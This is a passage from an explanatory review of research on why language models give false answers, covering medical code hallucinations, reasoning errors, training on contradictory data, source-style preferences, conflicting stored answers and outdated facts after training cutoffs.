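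The correlation could also hide an effect because the researchers appear to have used raw frequencies, whereas the trivia studies used logarithms. On a linear scale, concepts with 10 and 1,000 occurrences look almost identical next to one with 100,000, even if most of the learning happens between 10 and 1,000.

The correlation also does not cover most of the errors. When the phrases were already marked, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the expected code for 45% of them, an invented code for 14% and a real but different code for the remaining 41%. A real code for the wrong disease is also a plausible falsehood, and arguably more dangerous than an invented code, since checking it against the list won't catch it. The researchers did not report whether frequency predicts these errors. Some may be near misses, because the expected codes came partly from the company's own commercial software, a choice the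 researchers acknowledge favours their product.

A second measure, how specific each concept on the list is, did show the expected effect. The models invented codes slightly more often for specific concepts than for general ones (a correlation of 0.09). The researchers think general codes appear more often in training data.

The list's publishers retire old codes, and web pages seldom mention which edition a code comes from. The study found that, without retrieval, between 3.6% and 4.7% of the different codes the models gave were real but retired. Nearly all the invented codes were malformed. The last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit, which a formula calculates from the others, and in most versions of the test it was wrong in over 99% of the malformed codes. No edition ever contained a code with a wrong check digit, so the models can't have copied these codes from an outdated page.

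When the models chose from five candidates that a search program had found, the invented codes almost disappeared. GPT-5.2 produced none and each Claude model produced one. But their answers matched the expected codes poorly, with overlap scores of 12% to 15%, compared with 50% for a dictionary-based program.

### Errors of reasoning

A model can also be wrong about medicine when it has all the facts it needs. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had physicians examine the hallucinations that remained in models' answers. The physicians traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to gaps in knowledge.

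This partly depends on what counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues include any misleading medical content, while Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors. The tasks also matter. Some asked the models to read case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and put the events in order, interpret laboratory results or suggest a diagnosis. Because the report supplies many of the facts, these tasks leave more room for reasoning errors than a question about a rare drug would.

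HLTH (2026), a health technology outlet, gives an example of how such an error can happen. A patient taking enalapril, a blood pressure drug, has a dry cough. Drugs of this type often cause one, but this patient's cough began before the first dose. Several models still named the drug as the cause, and some recommended stopping it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so even though it had already identified that the cough came first. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* points out that avoiding the mistake requires no rare medical knowledge, only a check that the cause came before the effect.

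Training data may still have contributed, but not because it was scarce. HLTH's account attributes the error partly to the many texts that link dry coughs to this type of drug. A strong association can lead a model to ignore the evidence it is given, as in the earlier experiments where models chose a more frequent pairing over the correct one. If that happened here, more text about enalapril and coughs could make the error more likely.

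*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) measured models' knowledge and reasoning separately. The models averaged 92% accuracy on questions that checked whether they had the knowledge needed for a set of clinical reasoning tasks, but only 25% on the tasks themselves. They tended to make the same errors when asked again, which suggests that they were applying a faulty shortcut rather than guessing at random.

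A model that lacks a fact can give varying wrong answers, like the chatbot that gave three different birthdays for one person, but it can also repeat the same error. Dahl and colleagues asked their legal questions ten times each and found that all four models were more consistent than accurate, especially when naming courts and judges. A model that has learned little about a case can keep naming the same famous judge, so repeated errors do not always indicate bad reasoning.

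Kim and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt that more medical text is enough to fix the problem. On a test of medical hallucinations, recent general models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had higher baseline scores than several models specialised in medicine. However, the specialised models were older, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their training data.

### What a field's rate can show

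A high hallucination rate in a field is a good reason to check a model's answers there, if the test resembles the way people use the model. But it is weak evidence that the field's training data is thin, because the same rate could come from harder questions, a stricter definition of hallucination, a prompt that discourages the model from declining to answer, or bad reasoning about well-known facts. A low rate does not show that the data is complete, since a model may score well on medical textbook questions and still invent the details of a local guideline.

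Comparisons within a field are more informative. If a model names the right author for a famous Supreme Court opinion and the wrong one for an obscure opinion, scarce training data becomes a more likely cause, because the question and the court are the same. Another test is to give the model the right statute or guideline. An error that then disappears probably came from a gap in what the model could recall, while one that remains, like the error about the cough, needs another explanation.

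Neither method can separate the effects of conflicting data from those of scarce data when the two occur together. If two circuits disagree on an obscure point of law, a model may give a false answer about it for either reason. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would have to control a model's training data and vary only how much the documents contradict each other.

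## Models trained on contradictory answers

Researchers can control how much a model's training data contradicts itself by writing the data themselves. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and calculus. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. All problems were therefore equally common, and a model could not use frequency to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

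One such problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and then subtracts 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as an answer of 2x + 11. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. For brackets, the rule was to multiply only the first term, which turned 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5.

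### Why comparing two answers misleads

The usual test of whether a model favours correct solutions compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. Suppose half of the solutions to a problem are correct and the other half are spread evenly over ten different errors. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.05 to each error. It seems to favour the correct solution by ten to one, even though it gives the errors the same total probability. This ratio grows with the number of different errors.

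Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have produced:

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

In the example, this gives 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%, and the result would be the same with two errors or a hundred. A share above 50% means the model favours the correct solution more than its frequency in the training data explains. In the corpus with random errors, a problem had 12 possible errors on average, and the corpus contained only one of them.

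### Random errors and one consistent error

The table gives the correct solution's share of the probability.

| Parameters | Random errors, counting all possible errors | Random errors, counting only the one in the corpus | One consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

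When the errors were random, only the model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions most of the probability, at 59.0%. The effect would have looked much larger on the usual test, since the correct solution scored higher than the error in the corpus on 87.4% of the problems.

Very small models spread some probability over wrong solutions they have never seen, so the low shares for the smaller models don't mean that they preferred falsehoods. Krestnikov estimated this effect by training models on a similar corpus without errors. The smallest still assigned 36% of its probability to wrong solutions, while the one with 86 million parameters assigned them 0.3%. A second corpus with random errors, built by a different program, produced nearly the same result at 86 million parameters (59.4%). On that corpus, a preference for the truth appeared from 12 million parameters upwards, so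 the size at which it starts depends on the data.

None of the models favoured the truth when the false solutions followed a consistent rule. They gave the true solution the higher probability in slightly below 50% of cases, mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%. The models also did not favour original Wikipedia paragraphs over versions in which a program had consistently replaced some names with others, such as every "France" with "Japan".

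The random errors also led the models to produce new ones. Judging by its two shares, the largest model in the table gave roughly 17% of its probability to the wrong solutions in the corpus and 24% to wrong solutions that appeared nowhere in it. Contradictory data can therefore make a model invent falsehoods, at least when the errors vary so much that the model learns what errors generally look like.

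When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the models usually favored it. The smallest model gave the false solution the higher probability on 72% of the problems when 60% of the training solutions used the false rule, and on 90% when 80% did. Each problem has only one false solution here, so comparing two answers is fair. Random errors had less effect, even when they outnumbered the correct solutions. When only 20% of the training solutions were correct, the model with 86 million parameters still gave the correct solution 36% of the probability.

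The difference also appeared when the models wrote out solutions by always choosing the most likely next character. The model with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of the problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent errors.

### An explanation that failed

Krestnikov originally thought that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress. One correct rule covers thousands of problems, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one. On this view, the more information a false system takes to store, the more strongly a model should favour the truth over it. Krestnikov tested this prediction in two ways and withdrew the explanation when the prediction failed both tests.

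The first test picked one of several false rules at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's success rate in the usual comparison from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The higher success rate, which had looked like strong support, came entirely from splitting the probability of a false answer between two answers.

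The second test used a single false rule that added a number from a fixed table to the result of a multiplication. A longer table takes more information to store, so the share of the correct solution should have risen with the table's length. In the model with 86 million parameters, the share fell from 55.6% with one number in the table to 51.3% with 64.

That second test also produced an exception to the main pattern. A table with one number is a consistent false rule, yet models of every size favoured the truth over it, with shares from 55.6% to 63.0%. This rule affected only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it is still unclear which consistent errors a model will learn as readily as the truth.

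The effect of contradictory answers seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. In larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the same list of possible errors but varied how one was chosen. When the choice was random, the correct solution's share was between 54.5% and 56.8%. When the choice depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern the models could learn, the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. The drop could mean that the models had partly adopted the false pattern, or only that they were less sure of the correct solution. The correct solution was still about twice as probable as the error chosen by the pattern.

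These models are all tiny by commercial standards. DeepSeek V4 Pro has over 500 times as many parameters as the largest of them, and Krestnikov makes no claims about models of that kind. Mathematics also follows rules, whereas a singer's birth year is an arbitrary fact. If a model has learned two birth years for one singer, something other than such rules would have to make it favour one.

### Favouring some sources over others

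One possible reason is the kind of text in which a statement appears. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of personal details: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. Five biographies of each person in one style, such as a newspaper's, contained the first set, and five in another style, such as a novel's, contained the second. The researchers trained an existing model, LLaMA-2-7B, on these biographies and measured how often it gave a higher probability to the details from the first style. Each detail had two equally common versions, so 50% means no preference, and the comparison avoids the flaw that Krestnikov described.

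| Styles compared | Details from the first style favoured |
|---|---|
| Newspapers and novels | 63.9% |
| Scientific reports and novels | 61.8% |
| Newspapers and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific reports and social media | 59.1% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspapers and scientific reports | 50.3% |

The preference was moderate on average but varied by type of detail. Between newspapers and novels, it was 80.1% for birth dates and only 55.0% for employers. It persisted when the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so the model was not just matching the style of the question. Two Chinese models also favoured newspapers over social media, and larger models in the Pythia family did so more strongly.

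The people were invented, so neither version was true. The model favoured a style, which improves accuracy only if texts in that style are more often right. If a newspaper misprints a singer's birth year and a fan corrects it on a forum, a model with the same preference would favour the misprint.

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which features of a text go with statements that the rest of the data supports. They tested this by training a model on biographies attributed to two groups of invented newspapers. The groups disagreed about some people, and further biographies of those people, without a named source, mostly supported the first group. The groups also disagreed about other people, who had no further biographies. The model came to favour the first group for these people too, and its preference was stronger when the support elsewhere was more one-sided. It showed almost no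 preference when both groups had equal support. It could also learn a less obvious clue, such as whether a newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000.

The researchers then used the same method to change the original preference. When the additional biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When they supported novels nine times as often, the model favoured novels.

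Similar experiments support this explanation. In *Taken out of context* (2023), GPT-3 was trained on reports about invented chatbots from two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, that always disagreed. Other text confirmed the TechNews version for 75% of the chatbots it covered. For chatbots it didn't cover, GPT-3 gave the TechNews version 92% of the time, compared with 60% when the two sources were equally reliable.

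In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that such a preference can affect later learning. They marked accurate statements with one meaningless label and inaccurate ones with another. When they trained the model further on new statements, it absorbed those with the first label somewhat more readily.

Models may also need reliable sources to have something in common in order to tell true answers from false ones. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained very small models on equations from four invented sources. In one version, two sources were mostly right about every operation and the other two were mostly wrong. In the second, each source was reliable on different operations. The researchers could predict from a model's internal state whether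 its next answer would be true, but this was harder in the second version, where no group of sources was reliable overall.

All these experiments used either very small models or extra training on invented facts. Li and colleagues did not control LLaMA-2's pretraining data, so they could not show directly that its preference for newspapers arose during pretraining in the way they propose.

Repetition may override a model's preference for certain sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting documents along with each question. The models favoured information from governments and newspapers over that from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible information could reverse this preference. The documents were in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that repetition has the same effect during training.

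### Two answers stored in one model

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied conflicts in which neither version came from a more trustworthy kind of text. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had one biography each, and the other half had a second that contradicted the first about the person's university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other.

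The researchers trained four existing models, with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters, on all the biographies. They also trained a copy of each model on the same set without the contradicting biographies. The table shows the average probability that the models gave each answer about the first 1,000 people. The last two columns show the total probability of answers that were not in the biographies the model was trained on.

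| Model | First answer | Second answer | Any other answer | Any other answer, copy trained without the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 43.4% | 41.4% | 15.2% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6% | 39.8% | 20.6% | 34.8% |
| OPT-2.7B | 33.9% | 35.4% | 30.7% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 37.3% | 26.1% | 39.7% |

The contradiction split the probability almost evenly between the two answers. The models became less likely to give an answer that neither biography contained, although this may be because they were trained on two biographies of each of these people and the models' copies were trained on only one. Krestnikov's random slips, by contrast, led to new errors.

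The wording of a question could also change which answer a model ranked highest. Pham and colleagues asked about each person in five ways. For 49% of the people with conflicting biographies, GPT-2 XL ranked the first answer highest for at least one wording and the second answer highest for another. For the other models, the figure was between 65% and 69%. Even a chatbot that always picks the most likely word can therefore contradict itself when a user rephrases a question.

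To find where the conflict arises, the researchers translated each model's internal state into a next-word prediction after every layer (a stage of its calculation). GPT-2 XL's predictions became steadily more certain through the middle layers, whether or not its training data contained a contradiction. The difference first appeared at layer 40 of 48, where the predictions of the model trained on both versions started to become less certain. The other three models followed a similar pattern.

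Pham and colleagues then replaced part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from the copy trained without contradictions. At the most effective layer, always near the end, this changed the answer from the second version to the first in 21% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Changing selected attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words into the current prediction, usually worked better. Some heads supported only one of the two answers. The researchers found no set of heads that settled conflicts in general, and they think a model may store the two answers separately, so that the wording of the prompt determines which one it gives.

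Replacing a single layer's state worked less well for real facts, with success rates of 14% to 43%, probably because those facts had already appeared in the models' pretraining data. Pham and colleagues caution that contradictions added by further training may differ from those a model learns from ordinary web text. They also trained their models on the biographies 20 to 40 times, far more repetition than most biographies would get.

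### What different kinds of conflict should produce

Mistakes in training data should do little harm if they differ from each other and the chatbot always gives its most likely answer. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues generated text from 100 simulated writers describing an invented world. Each writer knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on this text got over 80% of the facts right when it always took the most likely word, because the correct answer was usually more common than any particular mistake. When it drew words at random according to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to 20%. *Transcendence* (2024) describes a similar majority vote in models trained on people's chess games.

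This only works if the mistakes are independent, and Abreu and colleagues point out that people often make the same ones. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested the effect of repeating one false answer by continuing to train Qwen2.5 models on 52 well-known facts. In some of the examples, they replaced the correct answer with a plausible false one, such as Marseille for the capital of France. When 10% of the examples were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were.

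The share of replies that matched neither answer stayed around 25% to 35% throughout. The repeated falsehood therefore mostly replaced the correct answer without making the models' replies more varied. The models had learned the correct answers before the experiment, which may have made those answers harder to replace.

The singer's birth year shows how these patterns differ. Suppose 100 documents give the year and a model copies their frequencies exactly:

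| What the documents say | If the chatbot always gives the most likely answer | If it draws answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| 60 give the right year, 40 are spread evenly over 10 wrong years | Always right | 40% wrong, with different years |
| 20 give the right year, 80 are spread evenly over 20 wrong years | Always right | 80% wrong, with different years |
| 60 give the right year, 40 give the same wrong year | Always right | 40% wrong, with the same year |
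| 40 give the right year, 60 give the same wrong year | Always wrong | 60% wrong, with the same year |

In the first three cases, conflict should do the least harm when the chatbot always gives its most likely answer. If it instead draws answers at random, they vary widely when the documents contain many different errors, and switch between two when the documents contain only one. The chatbot is most likely to repeat the same error consistently when a single false version dominates, as in the last case, or when that version appears in the kinds of text to which the model gives more weight.

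Real models will depart from these figures because they give some sources more weight than others and are sensitive to wording. Answers are especially unpredictable when the split is nearly even, since rephrasing the question may change the answer. As in the tests on court cases, asking a question several times can reveal scattered answers or a near-even split but is likely to miss an error that the model repeats consistently.

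The number of documents also affects the model's answer. If only three documents mention the singer's birth and each gives a different year, no year appears more often than the others, and the model has had little chance to learn any of them. It might give one of the three years or produce a fourth.

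## Disputed facts and facts that change

Researchers who study real facts can't control how many training documents give each answer, and they usually can't count them, so they need an outside sign that a fact has changed or is disputed. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) took these signs from the editing histories of Wikidata and Wikipedia to find out whether changing and disputed facts produce more intra-memory conflict, meaning competing answers to one question stored in the same model.

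### Edits as a stand-in for change and dispute

The static and changing questions came from PopQA, the trivia test based on Wikipedia page views. For each question, the researchers counted how often editors had altered that fact's entry in Wikidata. They classed facts with no edits as static and facts with more than one edit, up to a maximum of 23, as changing. This gave them 2,495 changing questions, and they picked 2,500 static ones at random.

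To find disputed facts, the researchers searched the pages on Wikipedia's list of controversial articles for reversions, where one editor changes a word and the next changes it back. For example, if someone changes "victory" to "stalemate" in an article about a battle and someone else restores "victory", the two words become the possible answers to a question about the battle. The researchers removed edits by anonymous users, which are often vandalism, and pairs of words with nearly the same meaning. People then checked the questions, which left 694, though they often disagreed about which ones to keep (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

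Edit counts are a rough measure of how often facts change, because correcting a wrong birthplace counts as an edit just as entering a new mayor does. PopQA includes questions about things like birthplaces and film directors, which stay the same, so some of the "changing" facts have probably never changed. The counts also don't measure how many training documents give each answer.

### Semantic entropy

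A model with two competing answers should vary more when someone asks it the same question repeatedly. Marjanović and colleagues asked each question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and calculated the semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of the answers varies. A program first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "1931" and "She was born in 1931" count as one. The formula is

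semantic entropy ≈ −(1/V) · Σ log p(g)

where V is the number of groups and p(g) is the total probability of the answers in group g.

If the probabilities of the groups add up to 1, a model that always answers 1931 for the singer with two published birth years scores 0. A model that gives 1931 a probability of 70% and 1934 a probability of 30% scores 0.61. One that has learned nothing about her and spreads its guesses evenly over ten years scores 2.30.

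Ignorance can raise semantic entropy more than conflict does, and a high score alone isn't enough to tell which is present. Marjanović and colleagues acknowledge that both can contribute. Their scores, which run from about 10 to 19, also depend on wording. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers have tiny probabilities and high scores even if they all mean the same thing.

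### What the three models did without documents

The models were Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2, each with about 7 billion parameters. All three are small and old by current standards. These are their closed-book results:

| Model | Accuracy, static | Accuracy, changing | Entropy, static | Entropy, changing | Entropy, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13.1% | 10.4% | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
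| Mistral | 9.0% | 7.2% | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2 | 12.4% | 8.7% | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 |

The models were two to four percentage points less accurate on changing facts than on static ones. But they got about nine in ten static questions wrong, so the test consists largely of facts they had never learned well. The researchers didn't match the two sets for popularity, so the gap may exist because the changing facts were a little more obscure.

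Semantic entropy doesn't rise consistently on changing or disputed facts. Llama-2's was slightly lower on changing facts than on static ones, and Qwen2's was no higher on disputed facts. The paper's summary reports "a greater degree of intra-memory conflict" for changing and disputed facts, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. The researchers conclude that things other than conflict affect semantic entropy.

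Their other evidence is that when a fact was changing or disputed, the models, before seeing any document, gave a lower probability to the answer they were supposed to adopt. The difference was far too large to be chance. But a model also gives a low probability to the answer when it has never learned the fact, so this doesn't distinguish conflicting training data from scarce training data either.

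### Changing a model's answer with a document

The results were clearer when the researchers gave the models a Wikipedia passage along with the question. For static and changing facts, half of the passages were genuine, and in the other half the researchers had swapped the answer for a similar name. They counted how often a model adopted the passage's answer when it had not given that answer before. Llama-2 did so for 78% of the static cases, 61% of the changing ones and 64% of the disputed ones. Mistral's figures were 71%, 52% and 63%, and Qwen2's were 61%, 45% and 60%.

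All three models therefore followed documents less often on changing facts than on static ones. If the same holds for genuine documents in everyday use, retrieval would help least with the facts that most need updating. Half of the passages were false, so the models were also easier to mislead about static facts.

Marjanović and colleagues attribute the difference to competing answers in the model, but Llama-2's semantic entropy before it saw a passage did not predict whether it would adopt the passage's answer. The number of edits was the best predictor. An increase of one standard deviation in edits lowered the chance of adoption by about 8 percentage points. Edits, popularity and entropy together explained only 14% of the variation (R² = 0.14).

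Llama-2 repeated its original answer in 9% of the cases with changing facts and 6% of those with static facts, which explains only 3 points of the 17-point gap between the two groups. Most of the rest must come from answers that changed but still didn't match the passage. Perhaps passages about changing facts are harder to use, for instance because they name several people who have held the same post.

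Augenstein (2025), one of the researchers, later described results from a newer set of real documents in the talk *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. Conflicts with what a model had learned were rare in this set, and models ignored the documents less often than artificial tests had suggested.

### Why disputed questions have no error rate

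*DYNAMICQA* reports no closed-book accuracy for disputed facts because they have no agreed answer. If historians differ over whether a battle was a victory or a stalemate, a grader can't mark a model wrong for choosing "victory", only for presenting that answer as settled. Counting such errors means judging how the model described the disagreement, which is harder to automate than comparing names or dates.

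Users may see no sign that another answer exists. *Same question, different history* (2026) examined disputes over who invented various technologies. A student who asks in Portuguese who invented the aeroplane may be told it was Alberto Santos-Dumont, while one who asks in English may not, and neither learns that the language affected the answer. Pham and colleagues similarly found that rewording a question about their invented people could bring up the other stored answer. The effect of language varied widely between models, so it seems to depend partly on how developers build them.

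*Hidden Commitment* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model may answer when given two contradictory documents. It may pick one without mentioning the contradiction, mention the contradiction but favor one side, or mention it and leave the question open. Leaving the question open isn't always best. If nine good studies support a treatment and one poor study doesn't, a useful answer would mention the exception and still recommend the treatment.

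Tests that allow only "yes" or "no" can't measure whether a model discloses that sources disagree, but they show how easily contradictory documents can change its answer. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) paired health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight, with two documents that disagreed, and used scientific evidence to decide which was right. GPT-4o got 77.5% right without documents. With both, it got 94.5% right if the correct document came first and 81.1% if it came second. Llama-3.1-8B got 77.9% right without documents, but only 59.6% with the correct document first and 54.4% with it second. Always answering "no" would have scored 73.5%.

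### Whether models mention a conflict

In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) measured disclosure in five recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They selected 86 difficult questions in psychology, economics and health that every model usually answered correctly on its own. Another language model then wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer to each question.

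In a multiple-choice version, which also drew on two older collections of questions, the models had to justify their choice in a few sentences. Only about a third of these justifications mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model had learned. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models flagged conflicts with them least often. Models that flagged a conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer, although Gemini and Qwen sometimes flagged one and still followed the document.

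Users may also miss a warning that the model has produced. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen noted the conflict more often in their thinking than in the justification, and chat programs often hide the thinking.

The researchers then gave the models more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from one of the false documents. The models nearly always pointed out the problem when a document was implausible, but did so only about a quarter of the time for the most plausible ones. The models themselves, rather than experts, rated the documents' plausibility, but the pattern is still worrying because readers are also least likely to notice plausible errors.

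These were conflicts between a false document and a fact the model had learned. In real disputes, by contrast, both sides may have good evidence and both may appear in the training data. A model that rarely flags a false document might still describe a famous controversy fairly, because encyclopedias and textbooks often set out both sides and give the model an example to follow.

### Training cutoffs and the weight of older text

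A model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, is often unclear. *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out that a model may give a cutoff date that is too early while making up events from long after its real one. Different stages of training may also use text from different periods.

Researchers can estimate a model's training cutoff from old versions of Wikipedia. They measure how well the model predicts the same articles as they stood in each month, and take the month it predicts best as the effective cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses this method, which Cheng and colleagues developed in 2024. The effective cutoff is often earlier than the one the developer reports.

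One likely reason is that people keep writing about a period for years afterward. A corpus that ends in June 2025 contains plenty of articles, books and forum posts about 2022, but only the first reports about May 2025. This makes a new mayor's name even rarer compared with the old mayor's.

New reports also seldom say that the old answer is no longer valid. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and, partway through training, replaced every statement of a fact with a new version. The models soon stopped giving the old answer, but they still confirmed it when asked whether it was correct, and they confirmed the new answer as well.

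### When a model has learned both answers

A model can give an outdated answer even when it has learned the new one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which a post such as chief executive, head coach or head of state passed from one person to another. They compared the probabilities that four open base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, assigned to the old and new names when the question included a date and when it didn't.

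The researchers kept only the cases in which a model gave the new name a reasonable probability when the question included a date, which were 28% to 66% of the total. In 4.1% to 10.3% of these, the model favoured the old name without the date and the new name with it. A one-line prompt giving the date restored the new name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which a date helped.

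This is better evidence of intra-memory conflict in real facts than *DYNAMICQA* provides, because it shows that one model can produce both answers. The rate was highest for heads of state, reaching 23.5% in one model. Heads of state presumably get more coverage than most football coaches, so a lack of coverage is not an obvious explanation. Hossain and colleagues suspect that the older names appeared more often in training, but they didn't count the appearances.

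Much larger models do the same. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts, which changed thousands of addresses at once. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models about these changes. For example, they asked which province contains Hòa Hiệp, a commune that was in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu and is now in Ho Chi Minh City.

At least 20 of the models had learned about the reform, in that they answered at least half of such questions correctly when the prompt mentioned it. Without that reminder, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the old addresses. When the question instead began with "as of" and a date after the reform, the share of answers that gave only the old province fell to 19% or less in 18 of the 20 models. It stayed at 54% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 62% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

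Someone who gives an old address might reasonably want the old province, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about communes by names that were valid after the reform. Claude Opus 5.5 then usually gave the new province first, which suggests that it had answered with old provinces because the addresses were old. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave only the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

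Telling a model today's date in its background instructions was less effective than putting a date in the question. With thinking off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses. With thinking on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. Phan and Nguyen didn't measure the training data, but they suggest that older text about the provinces may be more common.

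The reform also shows how a change can leave few documents that contain the new fact. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 gave the new province for all 29 provinces that had merged into one with a different name. But even with a reminder about the reform, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right new commune for only 65% of the renamed communes, and GPT-6 for only 40%. News reports covered the new map of provinces widely, but the new name of a single commune probably appears in far fewer documents.

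### Outdated or invented

An outdated answer was once true, unlike an invented one. Most accuracy scores, including those in *DYNAMICQA*, count both as wrong. But the two need different remedies, whether or not an outdated answer counts as a hallucination. A more recent source, or sometimes just a date in the question, can correct an outdated answer. If a model has invented a village councillor's birthday, it should be given a source that states the birthday, or else abstain.

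Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing answers with dated lists of everyone who had held a post. Their examples come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has a cutoff of September 2022:

- Asked who was governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, who was in office at the cutoff. Josh Shapiro took over later, so the model could not have learned the right answer.
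- Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, who had already left before the cutoff. The answer was out of date even for the model's own training text.
- Asked who coaches the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, it gave the name Bilić, which matches nobody on the recorded list.

The last answer looks invented, although Elbadry and colleagues warn that the list could be incomplete. One of these errors involves a famous club, another a large American state, and the third a much smaller club. This fits the idea that models give an old answer when they have learned one and invent one when they haven't, but three examples are too few to establish it.

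Phan and Nguyen's data also support this. Seven small models that hadn't learned about the Vietnamese reform gave the old answer for 88% to 95% of the places where both the commune and the province had changed. Their training data had plenty of text from before the reform, so they rarely had to make up an answer. However, many of the questions were multiple-choice and included the old answer as an option.

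Semantic entropy is of little use for finding outdated answers, because a model can answer consistently about a fact that has since changed. Elbadry and colleagues tested it and similar measures on six models, scoring each measure by how often it ranked a fact that had changed after the training cutoff above one that hadn't. The existing measures scored between 49% and 56%, where 50% is chance.

A probe that read the models' hidden states did much better, at 80% to 93%. It may have picked up how often that kind of post changes hands, or how long the last known holder had been in it. It can't have detected the changes themselves, which happened after the training text ended. In a simulation where only 20% of the answers could be checked, the probe found 63% of the outdated facts. A simpler method, based on how often each kind of fact changes, found 49%.

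### Chatbots and recent events

Most chatbots can now search the web, which largely solves the problem of the training cutoff for questions about the day's news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about BBC stories published the same day. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the best three answered 93.7% to 95.6% correctly. The questions were multiple-choice, so the chatbots only had to recognise the right detail.

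Chatbots seem to have more trouble with facts that changed some time ago. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a BBC study in which chatbots struggled to keep up with new European leaders and the new pope. The British consumer organisation Which? found that ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists, and that Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. The need for a search may be less obvious for a question about a tax rate than for one about this morning's headlines, and a search can also return an old page.

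A model is less likely to give an outdated answer if it has already learned about the change. When Phan and Nguyen supplied one passage from before the Vietnamese reform and one from after it, the seven small models gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time. Five models that had learned about the reform did so at most 5% of the time, although most of these were also much larger.

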